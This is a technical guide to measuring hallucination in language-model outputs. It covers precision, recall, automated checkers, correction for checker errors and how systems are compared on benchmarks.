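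A source fact can also be partly covered. "The ferry lost engine power" conveys the failure in fact 5 but not the time. In output A this makes no difference, because another statement gives the time. If this statement were the only mention of the engine, the evaluator would have to give no credit, give half credit or split the source fact. Any of these is reasonable if the evaluator treats every system the same way and reports the choice.

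### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a passage and a statement and estimates the probabilities that the passage implies the statement, conflicts with it, or does neither. These outcomes match the three verdicts. Such models are usually small and need little compute, but many accept only a short passage at a time.

HallDetect, which Oukelmoun and colleagues published in August 2026, is built around an entailment model with 435 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of the language models it works with. It has four steps:

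1. A language model copies up to ten claims from the output.
2. The program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks of whole sentences, which gives at most 31 overlapping chunks.
3. The entailment model compares every claim with every chunk.
4. The program scores each claim and combines the scores into a verdict on the whole output.

The score for a claim is:

- Score = highest probability of support in any chunk − highest probability of contradiction in any chunk

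The two probabilities can come from different chunks. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate the score with an eight-sentence news story about a city's transit plan and a summary that makes three claims:

| Claim in the summary | Highest support | Highest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
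| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The probabilities are illustrative. The story contradicts the claim about the mayor, because in the story the mayor praises the expansion and a council member votes against it. The story doesn't mention parking, so both probabilities for that claim are low and the score is near zero. To count contradicted and absent facts separately, an evaluator would need to choose a cut-off between their scores.

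HallDetect itself judges the whole output rather than counting facts. If any claim scores zero or less, it flags the output as hallucinated. Otherwise, it flags the output if the geometric mean of the claim scores is 0.5 or lower. Oukelmoun and colleagues tested it in this form because their test collections have human labels for whole outputs but not for individual claims.

The results below are for summaries of news articles, with F1 calculated from the two percentages.

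| Method | Flagged summaries that were hallucinated | Hallucinated summaries that it flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallDetect with Gemma 2 9B | 64.3% | 96.1% | 0.771 |
| HallDetect with Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 97.0% | 0.762 |
| HallDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 58.0% | 100% | 0.734 |
| Entailment model on the whole article and summary | 83.3% | 51.7% | 0.638 |

HallDetect missed very few hallucinated summaries, but more than a third of its flags were false alarms. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51.9% of the summaries in a standardized version of this collection are hallucinated. A program that flagged every summary would therefore have an F1 of about 0.68, not far below HallDetect's.

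The false alarms happen largely because one bad claim is enough to flag a summary. If a checker wrongly rejected just 5% of supported claims, and its errors were independent, it would flag 40% of faithful summaries with ten claims. The same errors would lower a precision score much less, because each would affect only one claim out of ten.

HallDetect also had the highest F1 on dialogue summaries and on summaries with planted errors, but not on biomedical answers. On the dialogues its best F1 was only 0.362, and 78% of its flags were false alarms. The comparison covered methods that run on an ordinary graphics card, with compressed language models from 2024, so it doesn't show how HallDetect compares with the best current checkers.

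### Why chunks can hide support

Chunks help a checker find a detail that it might overlook in a long text. In the transit story, only one sentence of eight mentions the mayor's support, so a checker could miss it among the others. But chunks can separate evidence that belongs together.

Suppose the ferry report were several pages long, with the departure on page 1 and the engine failure on page 3. A checker that read one page at a time would never see both events together. No single page would support "the engine failed half an hour after the ferry left", so the checker would mark this supported fact as absent, even if it took the best score from any page.

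Splitting the source into chunks can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe this as the main weakness of their system, because it can produce false contradictions. If one chunk says only that "it returned at noon", and "it" is another ferry, the checker may judge the claim that the Alder returned at 10:15 to be false.

HallDetect reduces these problems by including the whole source as one of its chunks, but it truncates any text that is too long for the entailment model, so even that chunk may be missing the end of a long source. Other solutions are to overlap neighboring chunks, give the checker several relevant passages at once, or use a language model that can process the whole source. These problems affect recall less because the output is usually short enough to check in one piece.

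### Question answering

A checker can also turn facts into questions and compare the answers from the two texts. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in both directions.

For consistency, a language model writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary, with the summary's answers, and then answers the same questions from the source. A different answer suggests a contradiction, and a question that the source can't answer suggests an absent fact. For coverage, the model writes 6 to 12 questions about the key information in the source and tries to answer them from the summary:

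- Coverage = questions that the summary can answer / all questions about the source

This coverage score is close to recall, but it gives credit for wrong answers. In Output A, the ferry got back at 11:15, while in the report it got back at 10:15. Output A still gains coverage because it answers the question "When did the ferry get back?" The consistency check may catch the error, but the coverage score stays the same. For recall, the checker should give credit only if the answers agree.

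Nguyen and colleagues try comparing answers by matching their words and by measuring how similar their meanings are. Word matching can reject a good paraphrase, and a measure of meaning may score 10:15 and 11:15 as nearly the same.

The method's rankings agreed fairly well with human rankings on long documents, with correlations of up to 0.68 for consistency and 0.74 for coverage. But some of the documents had 27,000 words, and a dozen questions can test only a small part of such a text.

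### Language models given the fact and the text

The most direct method is to give a language model the fact and the other text and ask whether the text supports the fact. The model needs no special training, can combine distant passages, and can follow written rules for rounding and hedges. The rules have to be complete. Do Rosario and Atef found that they had told only one of their two models to reject claims that name the wrong person or thing, so they corrected the instructions and reran the test.

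The comparison tested GPT-6 Astra, a leading general model, against Jev, a "decision model" that returns a label and a probability without writing text. Both checked the same 495 claims. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

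| | GPT-6 Astra | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 28 of 198 (14.1%) | 46 of 198 (23.2%) |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $8.93 | $0.05 |

The two are almost equal in balanced accuracy, but Jev accepted many more unsupported claims. Using Jev to measure a hallucination rate would make the models under test look more faithful than they are. Giving Astra more time to reason barely helped. Its balanced accuracy rose to 74.1%, and it still accepted 13.1% of the unsupported claims.

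A model trained for this task can be more accurate than a general one. FaithLens, a specialized checker with 8 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 in December 2025 at a much lower cost.

### How accurate checkers are on output facts

Do Rosario and Atef took the claims in their test from LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of claims that people labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks checkers by their average balanced accuracy across the collections.

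In November 2026, GauntletScore reached 79.5% on the full test set, matching the best published result, which came from a decision model called Nimble-v4-max. The top five published systems were within one point of each other. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, estimate a margin of error of about one point, so the order of the top systems means little.

The average covers very different tasks. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 90.6% on REVEAL, which consists of steps in chains of reasoning, but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, which consists of answers to experts' questions. The leading systems all scored between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA.

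The mix of errors also varies. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with each of its three models on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Model C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Models A and C differ by only one point in balanced accuracy, but they would give the same output different scores. Suppose an output has 100 facts and the source supports 75 of them. At these rates, model A would accept about 75 facts and model C about 65. The precision computed with model A would be right only because its two kinds of error cancel out. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them, as the next section explains.

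Checkers are especially likely to miss one wrong detail in an otherwise correct text. In a collection of 558 news summaries, each several sentences long, 57 were unsupported. Model A caught 21 of them and GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that model A got wrong, eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time. This suggests that checkers should do better on short facts than on whole summaries, but the benchmark doesn't test that directly.

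#### FaithBench

FaithBench is a harder test because its summaries are deliberately difficult. In 2024, Bao and colleagues tested 12 detectors on it, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. They counted a summary as hallucinated if any annotator had found a clear or questionable hallucination, and as faithful if it had no additions or only benign ones.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reported higher figures a year later, but on an easier test that used the majority's label and left out the questionable and benign cases. With the same instructions, GPT-4o's score rose from 56.3% to 62.5%, probably because of these changes and some added summaries. The best model when given no examples, o3-mini, scored 68.8%.

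Giving the model examples helped much more. Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, shows the model nine other summaries of the same article, with hallucinations marked by people. This raised o3-mini's score to 84.0%. The method is practical for testing many systems on the same sources, but people first have to annotate some outputs for every source.

These models are old by current standards, so the scores say more about the effect of examples than about what checkers can do now.

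#### Errors in the human labels

Some of a checker's apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 235 news summaries. Two people then reviewed the 41 cases where the models and the original human label didn't all agree. In 21 of those cases, both models disagreed with the original label, and the final decision favored the models in 15. With the revised labels, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%.

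The gains are probably overstated. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, and the models' verdicts counted as votes when the reviewers couldn't agree. Nobody reviewed the cases where the models and the label agreed, so any error they shared went unnoticed.

Even experts miss hallucinations. Most FaithBench annotators specialized in the subject, but in some batches they agreed no better than chance when they first labeled the cases independently. Agreement rose considerably after discussion. A checker's measured accuracy therefore also depends on how carefully people labeled the test cases.

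### How accurate checkers are on source facts

Most tests of checkers look at whether the source supports facts in the output. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) instead tests three methods for finding facts in a set of background texts that an answer leaves out. Each method lists the relevant source facts that the answer covers and those it misses. The share covered is a form of recall.

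The entailment-based method extracts facts from the answer and the source texts, drops source facts irrelevant to the question, and uses a language model to determine which facts imply which others. It merges source facts that imply each other. A source fact counts as covered if a fact in the answer implies it, directly or through a chain of other facts.

This takes many comparisons. With a facts in the answer and s in the source, the number is:

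- Comparisons = 2 × a × s + s × (s − 1)

For output A's eight facts and the report's ten, that is 250. The method also treats each fact in isolation. If an output said that the Alder left at 08:10 and that its engine failed half an hour later, the two statements together would imply the source fact that the engine failed at 08:40. Neither implies it alone, so the method would count it as missed. Checking each source fact against the whole output is safer.

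The question-based method generates questions about all the texts, answers each question from each text, and compares only answers to the same question. This requires fewer comparisons and gives the model more context. In the single-prompt method, a language model receives the question, the background texts and the answer, and produces both lists at once.

Dejl and colleagues ran each method with five language models on two collections of texts that contain conflicting information. They knew which texts each answer reflected, so they could estimate roughly what its score should be. The best single-prompt version, with Llama 4, gave a score consistent with that estimate 85% of the time, and the best question-based version, with gpt-oss-20b, did so 81% of the time. With every model, the entailment-based method was worse than both.

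They also checked the lists by hand for 50 samples from one of the collections, using the best version of each method:

| Method | Samples with fully correct lists |
|---|---|
| Entailment-based | 48% |
| Question-based | 66% |
| Single prompt | 88% |

A single error makes a sample incorrect, so a method that lists more facts has more chances to fail. The single prompt produces less detailed lists, which may explain part of its lead. Its results also depended more on the choice of language model. With gpt-oss-120b, it did much worse than the question-based method on the other collection, where the texts are long. In the cases Dejl and colleagues reviewed, it sometimes failed to match a source fact with the same fact in different words.

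Finally, they used the best question-based and single-prompt versions to score answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum, each with three web pages as the source:

| Model that wrote the answers | Question-based score | Single-prompt score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.66 | 0.73 |

These were the highest- and lowest-scoring of the five models under both methods. But changing the method moved gpt-oss-120b's score by 12 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models under either method. Dejl and colleagues think the question-based scores are lower because the questions cover more of the small details in the web pages. Recall figures from different methods are therefore not comparable, even for the same answers.

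Much of this difference arises because each method makes its own list of source facts. A list fixed in advance, like FineSurE's, would avoid this.

### The source alone or the source plus the web

A checker also needs a rule for which evidence counts. One that can search the web may find support for a true statement that isn't in the source. In the ferry example, the operator's website might confirm that the engine was serviced a week before the incident. Output A's precision would then rise from 6/8 to 7/8, although the report doesn't mention the service.

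Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) show in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that the choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. They compared human-written summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Four existing methods, including FActScore and VeriScore, used GPT-5.4 to extract and check the claims. In the main test, they checked claims against the source and web pages. They then repeated the test with the source alone.

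The table shows the average scores from the four methods with the source alone. The scores are roughly the share of claims that the source supports.

| Collection | Human summaries | Average of the five models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum (very long texts in Chinese) | 84.3% | 78.0% | +6.3 |
| DiverseSumm (several documents at once) | 81.6% | 75.1% | +6.5 |
| VISTA (video presentations) | 79.8% | 73.4% | +6.4 |
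| EurLexSum (EU legal texts in 24 languages) | 85.0% | 78.7% | +6.3 |
| SciNews (research papers) | 68.9% | 74.1% | −5.2 |

On SciNews, all five models scored higher than the human writers. With web evidence included, the human writers scored higher on SciNews, as they did on the other four collections.

Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the task. The human SciNews summaries present research papers to the general public, and their writers often add correct background that is not in the paper. The models' summaries stay closer to the paper, so their scores drop less when the paper is the only evidence. The SciNews instructions invited the models to explain technical terms, while the instructions for the other collections told them to add nothing.

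The recovery supports this explanation but doesn't prove that all the additions were sound background. If the human summaries are online, a search could return one as evidence for its own claims. Web evidence can also override the source. If a local newspaper wrongly reported that the Alder got back at 11:15, a checker that accepts support from either the source or the web could pass output A's arrival time, even though the source contradicts it.

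The checker's instructions matter as much as the evidence it sees. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from people and seven language models on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. People flagged an answer only if it contradicted a reference text or made a specific false claim. When told to flag anything the reference didn't support, the models tended to flag too many answers. Instructions that matched the human standard brought their labels closer to the human ones in most cases.

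These tests were meant to measure factual correctness, so the instructions should not have asked for faithfulness. For a summary or an answer based on supplied documents, the opposite mistake is to let the checker accept facts based on outside knowledge. The instructions should restrict it to the source.

Models aren't good at telling benign additions from unwanted ones without outside evidence. When Tamber and colleagues asked FaithJudge to sort summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted, it labeled only 10 of the 84 that people had called benign as benign. It is more reliable for the checker to first compare every output fact with the source, which gives precision and the hallucination rate, and then look for outside evidence only for the facts missing from the source. The evaluator reports separately how many of those missing facts are true. If the website confirmed the engine service,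 output A would still have a precision of 75% and a hallucination rate of 25%, and the evaluator would add that one of its two unsupported facts is true.

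## How to average over many outputs and correct for checking errors

An evaluation usually covers hundreds of outputs, each with its own list of verdicts. To report a single hallucination rate, precision and recall for a system, the evaluator has to combine the lists and account for both chance in which documents were chosen and the checker's mistakes.

### Pooled rates and per-output averages

Suppose a system writes two outputs. One has 2 facts, both unsupported, and the other has 18, all supported. Pooling the facts gives a hallucination rate of 2/20, or 10%, while averaging the two outputs' rates (100% and 0%) gives 50%.

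The pooled rate is the chance that a fact picked at random from all the outputs is unsupported. It suits someone who will collect the facts in a database. The per-output average is the share of facts a reader should expect to be unsupported in a randomly picked output, which matters more when each customer sees one answer. The share of outputs with at least one unsupported fact is a different measure, although it also happens to be 50% here.

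Pooled recall gives more weight to sources with long fact lists. If one output conveys all 5 key facts of a short source and another conveys 9 of the 45 in a long one, pooled recall is 14/50, or 28%, and average recall is 60%.

The choice can change a ranking. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained a small Llama model with five methods meant to make it more accurate, and checked its biographies against web search results. They averaged precision over biographies, but their claim counts also give the pooled figure:

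| Training method | Average precision | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 43% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 45% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 40% |

FLAME has the lowest average precision of these three but the highest pooled precision. The pooled figures are higher partly because biographies with more claims tended to be more accurate, and perhaps also because a biography with no claims counted as zero in the average. The differences in average precision are not statistically significant.

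### Refusals and other outputs without facts

An output without facts has no precision or hallucination rate, but its recall is zero if the source had facts to convey. Pooling leaves such outputs out of precision automatically. For an average, the evaluator has to decide what to do with them. Suppose a system produced the two ferry outputs, A and B, and then refused a third request:

| Treatment of the refusal | Average precision | Average hallucination rate |
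|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Precision set to 100% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Precision set to zero | 58.3% | 41.7% |

Published work uses all three. Annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a collection of claims in several languages, were told to count a refusal as correct because it adds no hallucination. Amatya and colleagues gave responses without claims a precision of zero. One of their training methods, FAITH, taught the model to answer in a word or so, and the model's precision on general questions was 10.1%. It rose to 78.1% when they left out the responses without claims. The ratio implies that only about 13% of the model's responses contained a claim.

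Leaving refusals out is the most sensible way to calculate precision, but precision alone then rewards a system for declining hard questions. On a set of short factual questions, the FLAME model declined 85.1% of the time and the untrained model 81.2%. FLAME correctly answered a larger share of the questions it attempted (21.5% against 18.1%), but a slightly smaller share of the full set (3.2% against 3.4%).

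The evaluator should therefore report precision together with the share of outputs that contain no facts, and count those outputs as zeros in recall. Including the refusal lowers the average recall of the ferry outputs from 35% for A and B alone to 23% for all three. Questions that the source can't answer need a separate count, because a refusal is the right response to them and there are no source facts to recall.

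### Confidence intervals from whole documents

Errors tend to cluster in the same output, partly because a confusing source can cause both the model and the checker to make mistakes. A thousand facts from 50 outputs therefore give less information about a system than a thousand facts from 1,000 outputs.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for the size of this effect. If m is the average number of facts per output and r is the correlation between facts in the same output:

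- Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the number of facts by the design effect gives the number of independent facts that would be equally informative. With 100 outputs of 20 facts each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 2,000 facts are as informative as about 690 independent ones. For an observed rate of 5%, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.4% to 6.6%. Treating the facts as independent would give 4.0% to 6.0%.

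In practice, an evaluator can skip the formula and use a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw documents at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every output and every fact that belongs to each drawn document.
3. Recalculate the rate, pooled or averaged as before.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

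If a system wrote several outputs from one source, the evaluator keeps them together when resampling. As *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) points out, resampling whole documents changes the unit of resampling but not the weights, so the evaluator is still estimating the same rate. In a test in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), six comparisons shared each context, and keeping the six together made the intervals 11% to 27% wider.

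The bootstrap is unreliable for small test sets. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow. In the extreme case, the sample has no unsupported facts, so every resample also has a rate of zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For clustered data, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes correcting this by adding to the sample one imaginary member with one success and one failure, which here would be a document with one supported and one unsupported fact.

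These intervals account only for the uncertainty from choosing which documents to test, not for variation in claim extraction. Amatya and colleagues ran the same extractor twice on the same responses and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. A larger test set also won't correct for a checker that makes the same kind of mistake every time.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for such errors in screening tests, which can miss sick people and flag healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

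Let h be the true hallucination rate, s the share of unsupported facts that the checker flags, and f the share of supported facts that it wrongly flags. The flags come from both groups, so the observed rate is:

- Observed rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives the correction:

- h = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the checker flags 80% of unsupported facts and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, and it reports a hallucination rate of 8%. The true rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Out of 1,000 facts, 40 are unsupported. The checker flags 32 of those and 48 of the 960 supported facts, so 60% of its flags are false.

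The correction works for precision too. In the previous section's example, GauntletScore's model C accepted about 65 of 100 facts when the source supported 75. Since it accepts 79.7% of supported claims and 20.5% of unsupported ones, corrected precision is (0.649 − 0.205) / (0.797 − 0.205), or 75%, which matches the share the source supported.

The same correction works for recall, but with different error rates. If a checker recognizes 85% of the source facts that an output conveys, and wrongly credits 5% of those the output omits, an observed recall of 61% means a true recall of (0.61 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 70%. The evaluator has to measure these two rates separately, because finding a source fact in a short output is a different task from finding support for an output fact in a long source. The correction can't account for facts that the extractor left off the list.

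### Why low rates are hardest to measure

The same checker, which catches 80% of unsupported facts and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, would give these results for systems with different true rates:

| True hallucination rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 4% | 8% | 60% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 6% |

The checker overstates low error rates and understates high ones. When the true rate is near zero, almost all the errors it reports are its own mistakes. This can happen even with a good checker. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini checked a set of 1,853 answers and missed only 4 of those that people had marked incorrect, but it rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. It would report an error rate of about 8.5% for a system whose answers were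 all correct and similar to those.

The correction removes this bias only if the evaluator knows f precisely, and f is itself an estimate from human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If o is the observed rate among n facts, and people have labeled u unsupported and v supported facts to measure s and f:

- Variance of h = [o(1 − o)/n + h² × s(1 − s)/u + (1 − h)² × f(1 − f)/v] / (s − f)²

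With 10,000 checked facts, 100 labeled unsupported facts and 200 labeled supported ones, the estimate of 4% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about zero to 8%. The last term in the brackets, the uncertainty about false flags, accounts for 96% of the variance. Labeling more supported facts would therefore narrow the interval much more than automatically checking another 10,000 facts, which would hardly change it.

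At rates this low, people could do better without the checker. If they labeled 300 randomly chosen facts and counted the unsupported ones, the margin would be about 2.2 points. These figures treat facts as independent, so the real margins are wider. Lee, Zeng and colleagues made the same comparison for seven language models judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the estimate from human labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier set of questions.

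An interval for the corrected rate should combine both kinds of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same point. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resamples whole papers, draws new values for the model's two error rates from the range consistent with the human labels, and applies the correction. If the observed rate is below the false-flag rate, the correction gives a negative number, and the study sets the estimate to zero.

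### When the checker treats systems differently

Measuring s and f once and reusing them for every system saves a lot of labeling, but it works only if the checker has the same error rates on each system's outputs.

Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 4%, but the second paraphrases more freely, so the checker wrongly flags 10% of its supported facts. The observed rates are 8.0% and 12.8%. If the evaluator corrects both with the checker's error rates on the first system, they become 4.0% and 10.4%. The correction widens the false gap from 4.8 points to 6.4 because it divides every difference by s − f, here 0.75.

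Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much worse cases in a test with biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. The raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With a second judge, the corrected gap was 22 points. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false certainty, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

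Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for every system, with an interval, and treating a clear difference between systems as a warning against sharing error rates. The absence of a clear difference isn't enough to justify sharing them. On the mathematics questions, the intervals were consistent with no difference, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 6 to 9 points when the two models were almost level.

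The share of flags that are false is even less reusable, because it depends on the hallucination rate as well as the checker. For the checker in the table above, this share falls from 60% to 6% as the true hallucination rate rises from 4% to 50%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate s and f. The evaluator has people label a random sample of the system's own facts, measures how far off the checker's rate is on that sample, and subtracts the difference:

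- Estimate = checker's rate on all facts − (checker's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the checker flags 8% of 10,000 facts as unsupported. In a random sample of 500, it flags 9%, but people find only 4.8% unsupported. The checker overstates the rate by 4.2 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 facts is 3.8%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen one in large samples. It can still be less precise than the human labels alone, as it would be in this example. A refinement called PPI++ therefore starts from the human rate and gives the checker a weight, λ:

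- Estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (checker's rate on all facts − checker's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to zero removes the checker's influence, and setting it to one gives the same formula as before. The best λ here is about 0.4, which gives 4.4%.

How much the checker helps depends on its squared correlation with the human verdicts, ρ². When people label only a small share of the facts, each label is worth about 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels without the checker. For the checker that catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%, that is 2.4 labels at a true rate of 25%, 1.4 at 4% and 1.1 at 1%. Arawjo suggests that a checker is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and is too poor below 0.2. By that rule, this checker is worth using at 25%, doubtful at 4% and too poor at 1%. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

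Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels for each system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labeled facts come from a set with a different hallucination rate, whereas Rogan-Gladen stays correct as long as the checker's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when people can label some of every system's outputs. Rogan-Gladen is for reusing old labels when there is good evidence that the checker's error rates are similar across systems.

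Evaluators can sample some facts more heavily than others, as long as they know each fact's chance of selection. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI agents, sampled claims separately by the checker's verdict and weighted the results by each verdict's share of all claims. Suppose people label 200 of the 800 flagged facts in the example and find 80 unsupported, then label 200 of the 9,200 unflagged facts and find 2. The unweighted share of unsupported facts is 82/400, or 20.5%. The weighted estimate is 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 1%, or 4.1%. One more unsupported fact in the unflagged sample would raise the weighted estimate by almost half a percentage point.

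### How far people agree

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth, though labelers don't always agree. In *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024), three people labeled each item for 2,025 summaries by nine models, on subjects from household tips to medical research. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60 on whether the source supports a summary sentence and 0.58 on whether a sentence conveys a key fact. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is zero when agreement is no better than chance, so 0.60 doesn't mean that people agreed 60% of the time.

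Agreement on support ranged from 0.78 for everyday conversations and household tips to 0.42 for medical papers, and agreement on key-fact matching followed much the same pattern. An evaluator therefore can't assume that labels for long technical sources are as good as labels for short chats. The key-fact figure may slightly understate agreement for recall, because two people can pick different sentences and still agree that the summary conveys the fact.

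Disagreement among human labelers matters most when hallucinations are rare. If labelers caught every unsupported fact but also mislabeled 2% of the supported ones, they would report a true rate of 4% as 5.9%. Correcting a checker to match their labels would reproduce that error, and the confidence interval would not account for it. When the measured rate is below about 5%, labelers' false alarms could make up much of it.

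Annotators in *UniSumEval* saw a language model's verdict and its reason for each sentence, which also raised their agreement. In a smaller experiment, agreement on support was 0.28 without the verdicts, 0.55 with them and 0.63 with the reasons as well. The annotators overruled 19.3% of the model's flags and 2.6% of its passes, so they didn't just copy it, but some of the added agreement may be shared deference to it. If an evaluator used labels made this way to measure that model's errors, the model would look more accurate than it is. *Beyond fabrication* used the safer design of never showing annotators the checker's verdict.

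Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. The two agreed on 78% of them and judged that 24 were not claims at all. Among the claims they labeled the same way, the checker was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so the reported precision was probably too low.

Agreement can be much higher when labelers work from the same short passage. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two extra annotators relabeled 50 claims using the original evidence, and all three sets of labels matched for 94% of the claims. The original labels cost about $7.50 per claim because annotators had to verify each one from scratch. At that price, 400 labels would cost $3,000, though checking a fact against a supplied source should take less work than searching for evidence.

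Scores need correcting even when the checker agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, uncorrected scores on rating scales produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced false findings but never eliminated them.

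## How to compare systems with the three numbers

Suppose the two ferry outputs came from competing systems. Output B has higher precision (100% against 75%), and output A has higher recall (50% against 20%). Ranking by hallucination rate gives the same order as precision, so the evaluator still has to decide how much precision and recall each matter.

### Why precision rewards saying little

A model can raise its precision just by leaving out its riskier statements. Suppose it could write ten statements, five with a 99% chance of being supported and five with an 80% chance. Writing all ten gives an expected precision of 89.5%. Writing only the first five gives 99%, although each omitted statement was four times as likely to be supported as unsupported.

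In June 2026, Santillana tested whether this affects rankings of real models, using the explanations of Formula 1 decisions mentioned earlier. The data covered 7,253 decisions from 157 races, each decision with a list of facts. For an undercut, where a driver changes tires before a rival to gain time on fresh ones, the list includes both drivers' pit laps, the move, whether it worked and the time gained. For a tire strategy, it includes the number of stops, the pit laps, the changes of tire type and the finishing position.

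A language model extracted eight types of claim from each explanation, such as pit laps and finishing positions. A program then compared them with the race data and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Six models explained a sample of 207 decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows the results for two of the languages:

| Model | English: precision | English: recall | English: F1 | Portuguese: precision | Portuguese: recall | Portuguese: F1 |
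|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% | 73.0% | 0.805 | 81.5% | 84.4% | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 83.8% | 0.858 | 88.7% | 46.2% | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 52.8% | 0.654 | 88.6% | 51.1% | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% | 46.9% | 0.598 | 85.5% | 48.3% | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82.0% | 42.0% | 0.555 | 85.0% | 49.3% | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.8% | 76.3% | 0.790 | 85.5% | 49.5% | 0.627 |

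In Portuguese, Grok had higher precision than Claude, but Claude had a higher F1. Claude's explanations averaged 11.7 claims and Grok's averaged 4.3. In Spanish, Grok again had the highest precision and Claude the lowest, and Claude again had the highest F1.

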